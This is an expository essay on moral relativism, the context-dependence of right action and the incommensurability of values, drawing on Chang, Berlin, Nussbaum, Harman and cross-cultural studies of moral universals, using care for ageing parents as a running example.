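# Whether values can be compared across contexts: relativism, context-dependence and incommensurability

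## What is being compared, and the positions in dispute

People in different societies, and in different periods of one society, disagree about what is good, admirable or required. Moral relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to a society, tradition or outlook. Moral objectivists hold that some moral judgements are true without that qualification, even if the right thing to do changes with circumstances. A separate dispute is about whether, given two good things, one must be better than the other or the two must be equally good. Both disputes arise when people compare ways of life between societies or periods.

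Suppose grown children in one society take ageing parents into their homes and defer to them about money and marriage, while old people in another live alone for as long as they can, draw a pension and pay for help. Someone who asks which arrangement is better could mean better for companionship, for independence, or for the daughters who do most of the nursing, and the answers may differ. Or they could be comparing two ideals, filial deference and personal autonomy, and using the households only as illustrations. Each arrangement also has a context, meaning the situation, society, period or practice to which it belongs. A society without pensions, for example, may be caring well for its old people in the only way it can. Finally, the person asking applies a standard that people in one of the two societies may not share.

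### Values, their bearers, and the respect of comparison

A value is a way in which things can be good, such as independence or beauty. A bearer of value is a thing, act or option that is good in that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a career and a beautiful sunset as examples of bearers.

Ranking values is much harder than ranking their bearers, the particular things that have those values. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines God trying to determine whether happiness or the pleasure of eating contributes more to a good life. God picks an arbitrary person, Mary, in one possible world and compares instances of the two values in pairs. The happiness of a good romance adds more to Mary's life than her favourite dessert does, but the happiness of a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance adds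 less than the best meal she will ever eat. God compares every such pair, then does the same for every other possible world. A comparison of the two values in the abstract would have to be some function of all those results, and Chang admits that nobody has much idea what the function is. She concludes that two values may resist comparison in the abstract even though many of their bearers are easy to compare. Someone can therefore judge two systems of care without first deciding whether family duty outranks independence in general.

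A comparison of bearers compares A with B with respect to some V, which Chang calls the covering consideration. She argues that V is needed by starting with comparisons that don't involve value. A stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. "Better" also needs a respect. Even chalk and cheese, which are proverbially incomparable, can be compared in taste, and oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy. V may also include several values. "Goodness as a way of caring for the old" presumably includes company, safety and independence, and how those combine is a further problem.

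The answer can change with V. In Chang's example, justice might be better than mercy with respect to a secure and legitimate state, and mercy might be better than justice with respect to being godly, without contradiction. So two people who argue over which society treats its old people better may find, once each has named a V, that they are using different ones and do not yet disagree.

Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays applies this point to two codes from different cultures, the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. The two can be compared with respect to reducing a trade deficit. A doubter will object that their intrinsic merits still cannot be compared. Chang replies that this could mean either that no covering consideration takes in the intrinsic merits of both codes, or that one does, such as goodness as a moral code, but the codes cannot be compared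 with respect to it. Only the second reading claims that the codes are incomparable, and she thinks that claim needs more argument than people usually give it.

The number four is neither tastier than the colour blue, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable. Chang explains this by saying that every term has a domain of application, the set of items for which it makes sense to ask whether the term holds. Lamps fall inside the domain of "tasty", though it is false that they are tasty. Numbers fall outside it. Two items that are noncomparable under one V may be comparable under another. Rotten eggs and the number nine cannot be ranked by taste, but the number may well be more pleasant to think about. When comparing societies, it is easy to miss the difference between scoring badly on a consideration and falling outside its domain. If V is "how faithfully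 the eldest son carries out his duties to his parents", a society that gives eldest sons no special duties falls outside the domain of V rather than scoring badly on it.

### Scales, and the word "incommensurable"

Comparisons can be more or less informative. An ordinal scale gives only an order, while a cardinal scale has a unit and so also gives the size of the differences. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, divides cardinal scales into ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero, and interval scales, which lack one. A yardstick is a ratio scale, so a two-foot stick is both one foot longer than a one-foot stick and twice as long. Fahrenheit is an interval scale. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. In Celsius, the same two temperatures are about −6.7 and −12.2, and their ratio is roughly 0.55 instead of 2.

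Different claims about value require different kinds of scale. "Twice as good" requires a ratio scale. "The pension helped old people more than the new hospital did" requires at least an interval scale, because it compares two improvements. "Better" requires only an ordering, so one act can be morally better than another without being better by any number of units.

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the diagonal of a square whose side is 1, a length now written √2. Real numbers can measure both the side and the diagonal, so the two lengths do have some kind of common measure. Aristotle applied the word to goods, which he thought were too different for money to measure truly, though it might measure them well enough for practical purposes.

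Writers since then have used the word for a jumble of ideas, and three of them cause most of the trouble:

- **No common unit.** Pleasure and fairness are incommensurable in this sense if no cardinal scale measures both. Chang would keep the word for this alone. A weak version says that no single unit measures all values, a strong version that no unit measures even two.
- **No ranking.** Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.
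- **Trumping.** James Griffin applied the word to cases in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another, however large. The use of one's limbs might trump the eating of chocolate in this way.

Trumping differs from the other two senses because it supplies a firm ranking, though values that lack a common unit can also be ranked. Other writers call values incommensurable when they cannot both be fully realised, when they do not reduce to a single value, or when a gain in one does not make up for a loss in the other. One option can still be better than another under any of these conditions.

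From here on, "incommensurable" has Raz's sense, which is also the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two bearers A and B are incommensurable with respect to a value V when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The phrase "without a common unit" is used for the weaker idea that two things can't be measured on a shared unit. Two bearers are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation describes how two things stand ("better than") and not merely how they fail to stand ("not better than"). If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, then bearers are incommensurable exactly when they are incomparable. Chang holds that there is a fourth, parity, so on her view two bearers can be incommensurable and still comparable.

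The term "incommensurable" is also used in the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend suggested that rival theories of nature can rest on incommensurable conceptual schemes. Aristotle explained why a rock rolls downhill by the purpose of its matter, and Newton explained it by gravitational force. Their concepts may overlap too little for anyone to assess either theory in the other's terms. Some relativists argue from such clashes between schemes. But this claim concerns what people can understand or assess from inside a scheme, whereas someone can understand the careers of a lawyer and a musician well and still find no ranking between them. The discussion below does not use this Kuhnian sense.

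### Two independent questions

The three-place comparison can be written as *Better(A, B; V)*. An objectivist thinks the comparison is complete once A, B and V are fixed, without specifying the speaker's society. A relativist thinks it has a hidden fourth place for a moral code, which makes it *Better(A, B; V; C)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* gives the example "It is wrong to sell people as slaves". For the relativist, this is true relative to the code of the United Nations and false relative to that of ancient Greece, and there is no answer to whether it is true until someone specifies a code.

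The first question is whether C is needed, or whether the standard itself varies between societies. Objectivists also need a V, so needing one does not make anyone a relativist, and neither does paying attention to circumstances. Whether a society has pensions is part of the description of A and B, and a judgement that depends on such context can still be correct without qualification. This is the point of what may be called the relative-to-context argument. Context-dependence is variation in what is right or good as circumstances vary, under a standard that may itself hold everywhere.

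Once every place in the comparison is filled, a second question is whether one of the two items must be better or, if neither is, whether they must be equally good. The answer to the first question doesn't settle this, because a single universal standard might leave some pairs unranked and a purely local code might rank every pair.

Greek writers approached the first question through custom. Herodotus, in his *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what price would induce them to eat their dead fathers, and they said that no price would. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what would make them burn the bodies, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus cites the poet Pindar's line that custom is lord of all. The story is good evidence of how tightly people hold to their customs, but it does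 not establish that each custom is right for the people who hold it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), ancient philosophers who doubted that morality was objective more often became sceptics, who deny that anyone has moral knowledge, than relativists. Relativism became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, under the influence of anthropology. The main influences were the sociologist William Graham Sumner's *Folkways* (1906) and, above all, the work of Franz Boas and his students, such as Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits. The American Anthropological Association's *1947 Statement on Human Rights* asked how a declaration of rights could apply to all human beings rather than just express values prevalent in Western Europe and America. Herskovits wrote it in response to a UNESCO survey, according to the association's *2020 Statement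 on Anthropology and Human Rights*. The encyclopedia distinguishes two theses that tend to be conflated in this history. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreement between societies is deep, widespread and more significant than the agreement. Metaethical relativism is a claim about the truth and justification of moral judgments, and it is what "moral relativism" means here.

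The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin did most to bring the plurality of values into modern political thought. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988, he described losing an early belief that every genuine question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together. Machiavelli had shown him that no state could combine two moralities, Roman civic boldness and Christian humility. He took from Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder the idea that each culture has its own centre of gravity. Berlin denied that this was relativism, which he compared to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, with no more to be said. He called his own view pluralism, meaning that people can pursue many different ends and still be fully rational and able to understand one another. He held that these ends are objective and limited in number, since they must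 lie within what he called the human horizon. A man who worshipped wood only because it was wood would fall outside it. Values within the horizon still conflict. For example, total liberty for the strong destroys the weak, so a society that wants equality must give up some liberty.

Berlin's coffee drinker poorly represents the relativists just described, who think a society's code has real authority over its members. Berlin still disagreed with them, because he thought people could criticise and even condemn another culture's values, whereas his relativist could only report a different taste.

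Berlin also describes values as incommensurable. The fact that values conflict proves little about whether they can be ranked, as George Crowder (2017) points out in *The Philosophy of History*, because a monist, who believes in one correct formula for all ethical questions, can accept the conflict and use the formula to resolve it. Berlin's distinctive claim is that no such formula exists. Crowder knows of no conclusive argument for this claim and rests the case on experience, including the regret people feel over a good they rightly gave up. He adds that there can still be good reason to favour one value over another in particular circumstances. So Berlin denies that liberty and equality have a general ranking, but his view doesn't settle how often two actual policies lack one. Neither does value pluralism in the broader sense, the view that there are several distinct values which do not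 reduce to one.

The two questions give four positions.

| | Of any two bearers, one is better or they are equally good | Some bearers are incommensurable |
|---|---|---|
| **The standard is the same for every society** | Bentham, Mill | Raz; Chang, who adds parity; Berlin, with the caution above |
| **The standard varies between societies** | A relativist whose local codes rank everything | A relativist whose local codes leave gaps |

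Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill belong in the first cell because Bentham measured all value by pleasure and Mill measured it by happiness. A person can also hold the view in the left-hand column without using a single measure of value. Donald Regan has argued that one of the three standard relations always holds between any two items.

Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, J. David Velleman and David Wong are well-known defenders of the lower row, but their relativism alone does not determine which column they belong in. Wong's work bears closely on the care of the old. He finds two broad approaches to morality, one centred on relationships and the goods of family and community, the other on rights and individual autonomy. Carol Rovane, who is also sympathetic to relativism, uses almost the same case. In her example, the claim that deference to parents is obligatory may be true within an Indian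 traditionalist framework and false within an American individualist one, and no one can embrace both.

Bentham would have judged whichever arrangement produced more pleasure to be better. Raz could apply one standard to both societies and still find that neither arrangement is better and that they are not equally good. Rovane would deny that there is a single standard to apply. A deadlock between the two families would not by itself show which philosopher was right.

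## Telling dependence on context from relativism

People often infer relativism from the fact that the right thing to do changes from place to place. The relative-to-context argument blocks that inference.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 6), Aristotle supposes that ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little. A trainer will not conclude that everyone should eat six pounds, since six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The philosopher Benjamin Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, lists some of the things Milo would have to consider, including his size, his training and whether he has a match the next day. The beginner should eat less than Milo, but this does not make the truth about diet relative to wrestlers or beginners, because a beginner who knew the facts about Milo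 would have to agree about how much Milo should eat.

Martha Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, compares moral decisions with navigation. A good navigator takes account of the weather, and nobody concludes that the resulting decision is only locally correct. In her view, a person who attends to the particular features of a situation and chooses well has made the right decision without qualification, and it would be right again in any situation with the same morally relevant features. She was answering writers who had tied the revival of virtue ethics to norms that are local in origin and application. She points out that Aristotle based his ethics on the virtues and still criticised the customs of his own city.

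The relative-to-context argument puts the point in general form:

1. What it is right to do can differ between two cases because the circumstances differ.
2. A single standard can produce that difference when people apply it to both cases.
3. Moral relativism is true only if the standard itself varies between societies.
4. So a difference between two societies in what it is right to do does not, by itself, show that moral relativism is true.

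Relativists can accept every step of this argument, because it only removes one common reason for doubting that any standard holds everywhere, without establishing that one does. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Shelly Kagan notes that someone who has made a promise has an obligation that other people lack, and that believers in absolute principles have no trouble accepting this. He concludes that an interesting form of relativism requires differences in the basic principles themselves.

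### One rule or many

Let *a* be an act and *c* the circumstances in which someone does it. A rule *f* takes both as inputs and gives a verdict, *f(a, c)*, such as "right" or "wrong". Context-dependence means that for some act and some pair of circumstances,

*f(a, c₁) ≠ f(a, c₂)*.

Relativism gives each society *s* a rule of its own, *f_s*, and holds that for some act and some circumstances,

*f_s(a, c) ≠ f_t(a, c)*.

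Only the circumstances change in the first line, and only the rule changes in the second. The subscript has the same function as the hidden place for a moral code in *Better(A, B; V; C)*.

Nobody has to be able to write *f* down as a formula. Nussbaum follows Aristotle in treating ethical rules as summaries of wise particular decisions, which people should revise when new circumstances arise, as they do with rules in medicine. A mathematical function requires only that the same inputs always give the same output, which she accepts. Hole objects to the priority she gives to perceiving particulars. If Milo simply sees that white meat is the right food, and a second Milo sees that a doughnut is, there seems to be no principled way to tell which of them is wrong, and relativism returns. He thinks she should say instead that Milo is applying a principle he has learned so thoroughly that he no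 longer spells it out, although perceiving the particular would then no longer have priority. This dispute is about how people know what *f* requires, whereas the relative-to-context argument needs only that there be a correct answer in Milo's case.

The standard example of a difference in custom comes from a relativist. Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, observes that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. Both may be subject to one principle, that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. So *f*(driving on the left, England) is "right" and *f*(driving on the left, France) is "wrong". Harman's definition of relativism about what people ought to do excludes such cases. It covers a pair of people, A and B, only if they meet four conditions:

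1. Some moral demand, D, binds A.
2. D does not bind B.
3. Morality still demands something of B.
4. No more basic moral demand binds them both and explains, given their situations, why D binds only A.

The third condition sets aside infants, who are subject to no moral demands at all. Jack and Mary fail the fourth.

Milo's dietary needs do not depend on what anyone thinks, whereas the correct side of the road to drive on depends on what people have decided and expect. Kagan separates two senses of "objective". A matter can be objective because there are right and wrong answers about it, or because the answers do not depend on anyone's attitudes. The side of the road is objective only in the first sense, and the relative-to-context argument requires only that sense.

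The funeral customs of Herodotus's Greeks and Callatiae are harder to classify. One rule might cover both: treat your dead parents in the way your community understands as honouring them. The Greeks' burning of their dead and the Callatiae's eating of theirs would then be two local signs of respect, and Kagan counts different ways of showing respect among the surface differences that leave basic principles untouched. But the Callatiae cried out in horror at the thought of burning their parents, and English drivers don't react that way to the thought of driving on the right. The Callatiae may have believed that fire harmed the dead, in which case they disagreed with the Greeks about a fact. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general argument that religious and metaphysical beliefs account for much moral diversity. Or the Callatiae may have thought that burning a parent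 was wrong for anyone, whatever the mourners meant by it, in which case the proposed rule misdescribes what they believed.

Herodotus does not give their reasons, so we can't tell from the story which reading is right. The evidence for relativism would be better if a Greek and a Callatian considered one particular cremation, agreed on all the facts about it, including what it meant to the mourners, and reached opposite verdicts that were both correct. Harman's definition of relativism about the truth of moral judgements requires both judgements to be about one particular act, rather than about an act in one society and "the same act" in another.

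### Local and radical relativism

In *The Practice of Value*, Joseph Raz (2001) uses the word "relativism" for views on both sides of this distinction. His local relativism makes the rightness of at least some actions depend on the practices of a place, but the norms that give those practices their authority hold at all times and places. "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", as people usually understand it, is an example, and Raz thinks nobody could deny the milder forms. A thoroughgoing version makes the rightness of every action depend on social practice but still rests on a universal norm. Radical relativism instead makes the validity of every evaluative standard depend on social conditions.

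Both local versions use one *f* and include local practice among the circumstances. Radical relativism has only the separate *f_s*. Raz warns that radical relativism risks contradiction, because one can ask whether the claim that all value is socially relative is itself socially relative. If it isn't, the claim has at least one exception, and if it is, the claim holds only in some societies.

Raz rejects radical relativism but thinks that many values exist because of social practices. The excellences of Greek tragedy did not exist before people wrote and performed tragedies. Once such a value exists, he argues, it bears on everything without restriction, even after the practice has died out, so its local origin does not make it valid only locally.

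Paul Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, explains how a local norm can depend on a universal one. Slurping noodles is polite in Tokyo because it shows appreciation. A parent elsewhere may tell a child that slurping is rude "here", which sounds like a description of local custom that a diner in Tokyo could also accept. Boghossian thinks the remark gives the child a reason to stop only because people also accept a norm that applies to everyone: in certain matters, people should behave as the community around them finds appropriate. He calls this structure "absolutist relativism" and admits the label is an oxymoron.

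In chapter 8 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon calls the general position parametric universalism. Fixed moral principles take local conditions as parameters, much as one physical law gives different boiling points for water at sea level and on a mountain. The position is weaker than some other views called universalism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in Ethics* (1998) describes one on which principles that hold for everybody must also prescribe the same for everybody, as when human rights advocates hold that all people have the same rights. Parametric universalism requires that the principles apply to everyone but allows what they prescribe to vary.

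### A test, and how it can become trivial

One can test a norm that seems to vary between societies by writing the relevant circumstances into it and asking whether the people who accept the completed norm mean it to hold for everyone. If they do, the variation was context-dependence. If they would still have to add "for us", relativism remains a possible explanation. For example, "drive on the left" becomes "drive on the side that local law and custom designate", which English and French drivers can both accept for all drivers.

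Completing a norm takes some care, because it may apply to people by location or by membership in a society. Kagan points out that "when in Rome" ties a norm to a person's location, so that it binds visitors, while other norms may bind the members of a society wherever they go. The rule of the road plainly depends on location, but a duty to support one's parents might still bind a person who moves abroad. He suspects that most relativists about morality, and not only about dress or etiquette, have membership in mind, and that their slogan should be "When you are a Roman, do as the Romans do".

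The more serious difficulty is what may count as a circumstance. Suppose "is accepted here" always may. Then anyone can take the relativist's separate rules and define

*g(a, c, s) = f_s(a, c)*,

where *s* is the society of the person acting. This *g* is a single rule with the society as one more input. Its completed norm is "do whatever your society's code requires", and that norm applies to everyone. A change of notation has turned a relativist into a universalist, and the test no longer excludes anything.

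Only some forms of relativism can be restated as dependence on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent relativism, where the relevant standards are those of the people whose conduct is being judged, from appraiser relativism, where they are those of whoever is judging. The agent's society is a fact about the agent, so it fits easily among the circumstances of the act, but the appraiser's society does not. If a Greek and a Callatian judge the same cremation by different standards, no further detail about the cremation will reconcile their verdicts.

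Agent relativism is hard to distinguish from universalism for this reason. Harman doubts that one view Richard Brandt called relativism is really a form of it. On that view, an act is wrong for members of a society if the principles their society recognises imply that it is wrong, and Harman notes that this looks like a moral principle that applies to everyone. In *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, John Tilley examined 24 candidates for the label "cultural relativism". He found none that was at once clear, plausible enough to take seriously and faithful to relativists' aims, one of which is to offer an important alternative to universalism.

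Harman, a relativist, considers the objection that his fourth condition can never hold, because there must be some reason why A is subject to D and B is not, and that reason will be a more general principle covering both. He answers that the principle need not be a moral demand. It may be rational for A to accept D and not rational for B, given what each of them already accepts, and then the only demand on both is to be rational. J. David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, likewise says that a relativist must take a community's mores to be norms that derive from nothing further. On either view, *g* correctly describes who is subject to what, but nobody has a moral duty to follow *g*. So the completed norm must be a moral norm that explains the verdicts, not just a function that fits them, to pass the test.

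A universal duty to follow the local code would also justify too much. According to an often-told story, medieval samurai tested their swords before battle by cutting through a passer-by, a custom called *tsujigiri*. Miranda Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, draws on Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams to question whether this custom was generally accepted. The passers-by presumably did not accept it, and neither did the people who cared about them or ran the same risk. Fricker adds that even if the samurai had been powerful enough to silence all criticism, so that the killings counted as acceptable, that would not have made them acceptable.

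Kagan also argues that if each code is correct for the members of its own society, no society can have a mistaken code. A reformer who condemned slavery where the code permitted it would be saying something false, and it would become true only if enough people came to agree.

Acceptance should therefore count as a circumstance only where a further reason explains why it matters. Local driving conventions matter because drivers who ignore them hit other cars. Customs about slurping matter because other people will take it as thanks or as rudeness, depending on the place. Scanlon offers a principle for cases in which people need some rule and several rules would be reasonable. If a community has settled on one of them, it is wrong to break it merely for one's own convenience. Laura Valentini has proposed a broader duty, which Nieswandt describes in *Must I Honor Your Convictions*, a review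 of Valentini's 2023 book. Valentini holds that people have a pro tanto duty, one that other considerations can outweigh, to obey local social norms even when they think them unjustified. An atheist would have such a duty to dress modestly in a religious building, for example. Her name for the view, the Agency-Respect View, points to the reason, which is respect for the agency of others. Because the duty is only pro tanto, someone who accepts it need not endorse everything a society accepts.

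A quick check is to imagine the local practice reversed. If England switched to driving on the right, that would become correct there for the same reason that driving on the left is correct now. If everyone in medieval Japan had approved of *tsujigiri*, it would still have killed the passer-by, so the objection to it would remain. Boghossian draws a similar line. He finds it plausible that people should adapt their table manners to local practice, but not their views on the treatment of children or the sick. Extending the etiquette model to all of morality also means giving up the familiar arguments that absolute moral facts would be mysterious and that nobody could know them, because the model itself contains a universal norm that people are supposed to know.

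### Nussbaum's three objections

A single rule is of little use unless people in different societies face the same questions. Nussbaum finds a way of identifying those questions in Aristotle. Aristotle begins with a sphere of life in which nearly every human being has to make choices, such as the fear of death or the distribution of limited resources. Under a thin definition, the corresponding virtue (here courage or justice) is a reliable disposition to act well in that sphere, whatever that involves. A thick definition specifies what acting well involves, and societies disagree about this.

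She uses the word "thunder" as a comparison. People first used it for a noise in the clouds, whatever it turned out to be, so the story about Zeus and the scientific explanation are rival accounts of the same thing. In the same way, she treats Aristotle's "greatness of soul" and Christian humility as rival accounts of the proper attitude to one's own worth. A law in the Greek city of Cyme automatically convicted a man of murder if the prosecutor could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Aristotle considered this a stupid answer to a question about justice that every city faced.

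Nussbaum herself raises three objections to this method. One is that the question is shared but has no single answer. People who want to define thunder have experienced thunder itself, but those who want to define courage share only the experience of danger, and there may be no one right response to it. Nussbaum concedes that debate may eliminate many candidates, including the law of Cyme, and still leave a few acceptable accounts. She also concedes that one general account may allow several local versions. For example, friends in England and friends in ancient Athens have different customs about visiting, but both friendships can involve mutual enjoyment and wishing each other well.

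These concessions do not amount to relativism. If two rules *f₁* and *f₂* both survive criticism, both are acceptable for everyone, whereas the relativist assigns different rules to different societies. But the two rules may disagree about a case, and the objectivist's method would not settle which to follow.

Nussbaum considers the next objection the really serious threat. Culture shapes the experiences themselves, so there may be no common sphere for a word like "moderation" to pick out. Her main example is Michel Foucault's history of sexuality. On his account, the Greeks grouped sexual desire with hunger and thirst as an appetite to master, and they gave little moral weight to whether a man's partner was male or female. Modern debates about homosexuality therefore do not simply continue a Greek debate. The objection challenges *c*, because a common rule needs circumstances that both societies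 can recognise.

She accepts that no description of experience is neutral but denies that this makes all descriptions equally good. She also argues that relativists understate how much people share. Everyone past early childhood knows that they will die. Infants everywhere start out hungry and dependent, and human bodies use nutrients in the same way in every culture. Modern readers find the ideas about death and womanhood in Sophocles' *Antigone* strange but still care what its characters choose. Traditional societies tend to assess a new technology as a possible solution to a problem they already have.

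This evidence is stronger for some spheres than for others. Greeks and Christians both needed food, so they faced a common question about hunger, but that does little to show that they had the same question in mind about self-worth. For self-worth, Nussbaum relies on the history of a term. "Greatness of soul" passed from Aristotle to the Stoics and then to the Church Fathers, and although its content changed, it is reasonable to see one continuing argument. That history can't show that societies with no contact with one another were addressing the same question.

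The last objection Nussbaum considers is that some virtues merely make up for defects that people could remove. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would end generosity, since people must own things to give them away. A critic can answer that a society without private property might not need generosity. Karl Marx went much further and argued that communism would end bourgeois justice by removing the conditions that call for it. Nussbaum agrees that human life is possible without private property, so she leaves open whether generosity belongs on the list of virtues. Mortality and the need for food and for other people's help are different, because a being without them would not be living a human life. She doubts that justice or courage will become unnecessary and warns that removing one problem often creates another. Abolishing property, for example, would take away the freedom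 to give.

### From verdicts to rankings

Marx's challenge shows a limit of *f*. A rule that takes circumstances as an input can identify the right way to act under private property without evaluating private property itself. It can also approve different acts in different contexts without ranking those acts. For example, Milo and the beginner may both eat the right amount, but it does not follow that one has eaten better than the other, or that they have eaten equally well.

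The same is true of wrongs. In "Of Cannibals", which Fricker defends against the usual relativist reading, Michel de Montaigne condemned cannibalism in the New World. But he thought it more barbarous to torture and roast a living man, as his countrymen had done in their religious wars, than to roast and eat a dead one. A rule that both acts are wrong would not have given him that ranking. He had to compare them in a particular respect, their barbarity, and have some idea of how barbarous each was.

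The two ways of caring for old people raise the same problem. Suppose the children who take their parents in and the children who leave theirs to a pension and paid help all do what is right in their own circumstances. *f* then returns "right" for both, but that doesn't settle which society cares better for its old people.

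## Judging the case for relativism

Relativists need more than a difference in customs to establish their view. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman observes that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown any one set of norms to be valid for everyone. He grants that this proves nothing and only makes it worth asking whether several moralities could each be valid locally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most relativists go further. They argue that in many basic disagreements between societies, neither side is less reasonable or less well informed, and that the best explanation is that no single standard covers both. Objectivists usually answer that at least one side has made a mistake of fact or logic, often because of prejudice or self-interest.

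Neither side can prove its claim about every disagreement. They are arguing about what we can plausibly expect, and the answer depends partly on how much moralities really differ.

### How much moralities differ

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that very deep disagreement was impossible. A translator who finds foreigners saying one false thing after another about trees should conclude that the word they are using does not mean "tree", and Davidson held that the same goes for moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist can reply that nobody suspects a mistranslation just because two peoples laugh at different things, and that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". It is hard to settle which of the two "wrong" resembles more without looking at actual moralities.

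In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) studied sixty societies. They predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They used a sample that anthropologists had built to represent every region of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable records, and a trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had spent more than a year there. Two of the researchers coded 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that looked relevant. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

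Of the 962 observations of a moral attitude to one of the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Respect for property appeared in 90 per cent of the societies, helping kin in 78 per cent and fairness in only 15 per cent. The researchers attribute some of this variation to thin records and to a strict definition of fairness, on which the coders' initial agreement was little better than chance.

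The figure of 961 out of 962 is less decisive than it seems, because coders had to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They also counted a ban on theft even if it protected only members of the thief's own group. Still, the result is strong evidence against John Locke's claim, quoted in the paper, that almost every moral principle is condemned by some society.

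The study provides much less evidence about how societies rank these values, because the coders recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or which value took priority when two conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that rankings varied a great deal. Family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and some peoples insisted on revenge where others gave it up for the sake of solidarity. In a comment printed with the article, David Wong doubts that any framework justifies a single correct answer to every such conflict. Confucius and Xunzi, a later Confucian, both valued family and public justice, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

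Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to search 9,653 paragraphs on ethics for lists of terms they had drawn up for each of the seven values. Most of the values again turned up in most societies, with small differences between regions. But the method overcounts badly. In the paragraphs that people had already coded, it caught 110 of the 138 about family values and wrongly flagged another 469. It found fairness in 58 per cent of the original sixty societies, whereas the human coders had found it in 15 per cent. The authors argue that the overcounting is about the same in the new societies, so the true frequencies should be similar too. The word counts are reasonable evidence of how often a subject comes up, but weaker evidence of approval, because "clan" counts towards family values whatever the ethnographer wrote about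 clans.

The researchers also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin admired raids on an enemy's cattle. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. The researchers interpret such cases as one cooperative value outweighing another. This interpretation fits the cattle raids well, since they displayed courage, but it is harder to apply to the !Kung, who according to their ethnographer had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity.

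Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found a similar mixture of agreement and difference on a narrower question. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, they collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The same qualitative pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but its strength varied substantially.

The evidence supports relativists who say that societies share many values but rank them differently more than it supports those who say that anything goes. But it cannot show that either group is right about moral truth. If evolution gave all humans a liking for cooperation, as Curry and his co-authors believe, people everywhere would approve of it whether or not their approval was correct. And two societies may rank family and justice differently because one is mistaken.

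### Five kinds of relativism

Harman derives his relativism from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, meaning they intend to act on it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the non-moral facts, poor reasoning or some non-moral mental defect. A legal demand, by contrast, can bind someone who has no reason to obey it. The second assumption is that two rational, informed people can accept different demands, even in their most basic principles. Harman thinks, for example, that a demand not to cause animals needless suffering applies to typical middle-class Americans. Typical Hopi, as the philosopher Richard Brandt described them, did not accept so strong a demand, and Harman does not attribute this to ignorance or irrationality.

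According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman holds that telling people they morally ought to do something implies that they have reasons that could motivate them. He argues that people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave, so what they morally ought to do is relative to that agreement.

The argument depends mainly on the first assumption. William Frankena objected that a reason can justify an act without being able to motivate the agent. Harman replies that nobody has given independent evidence that "reason" has separate justifying and motivating senses. But he also accepts that some professional killers, who are neither confused nor ill informed, are not subject to the demand not to kill. If someone is more confident that those killers act wrongly than that moral demands depend on acceptance, they have good grounds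 for rejecting the assumption.

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues that relativism is part of the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements, such as those between traditions centred on community and traditions centred on individual rights. His evidence includes what he calls moral ambivalence, which people experience when they see that those they disagree with are being reasonable and become less sure that their own view is the only right one. According to a review of his earlier book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks universalists explain this poorly because they typically deny that there are several basic values.

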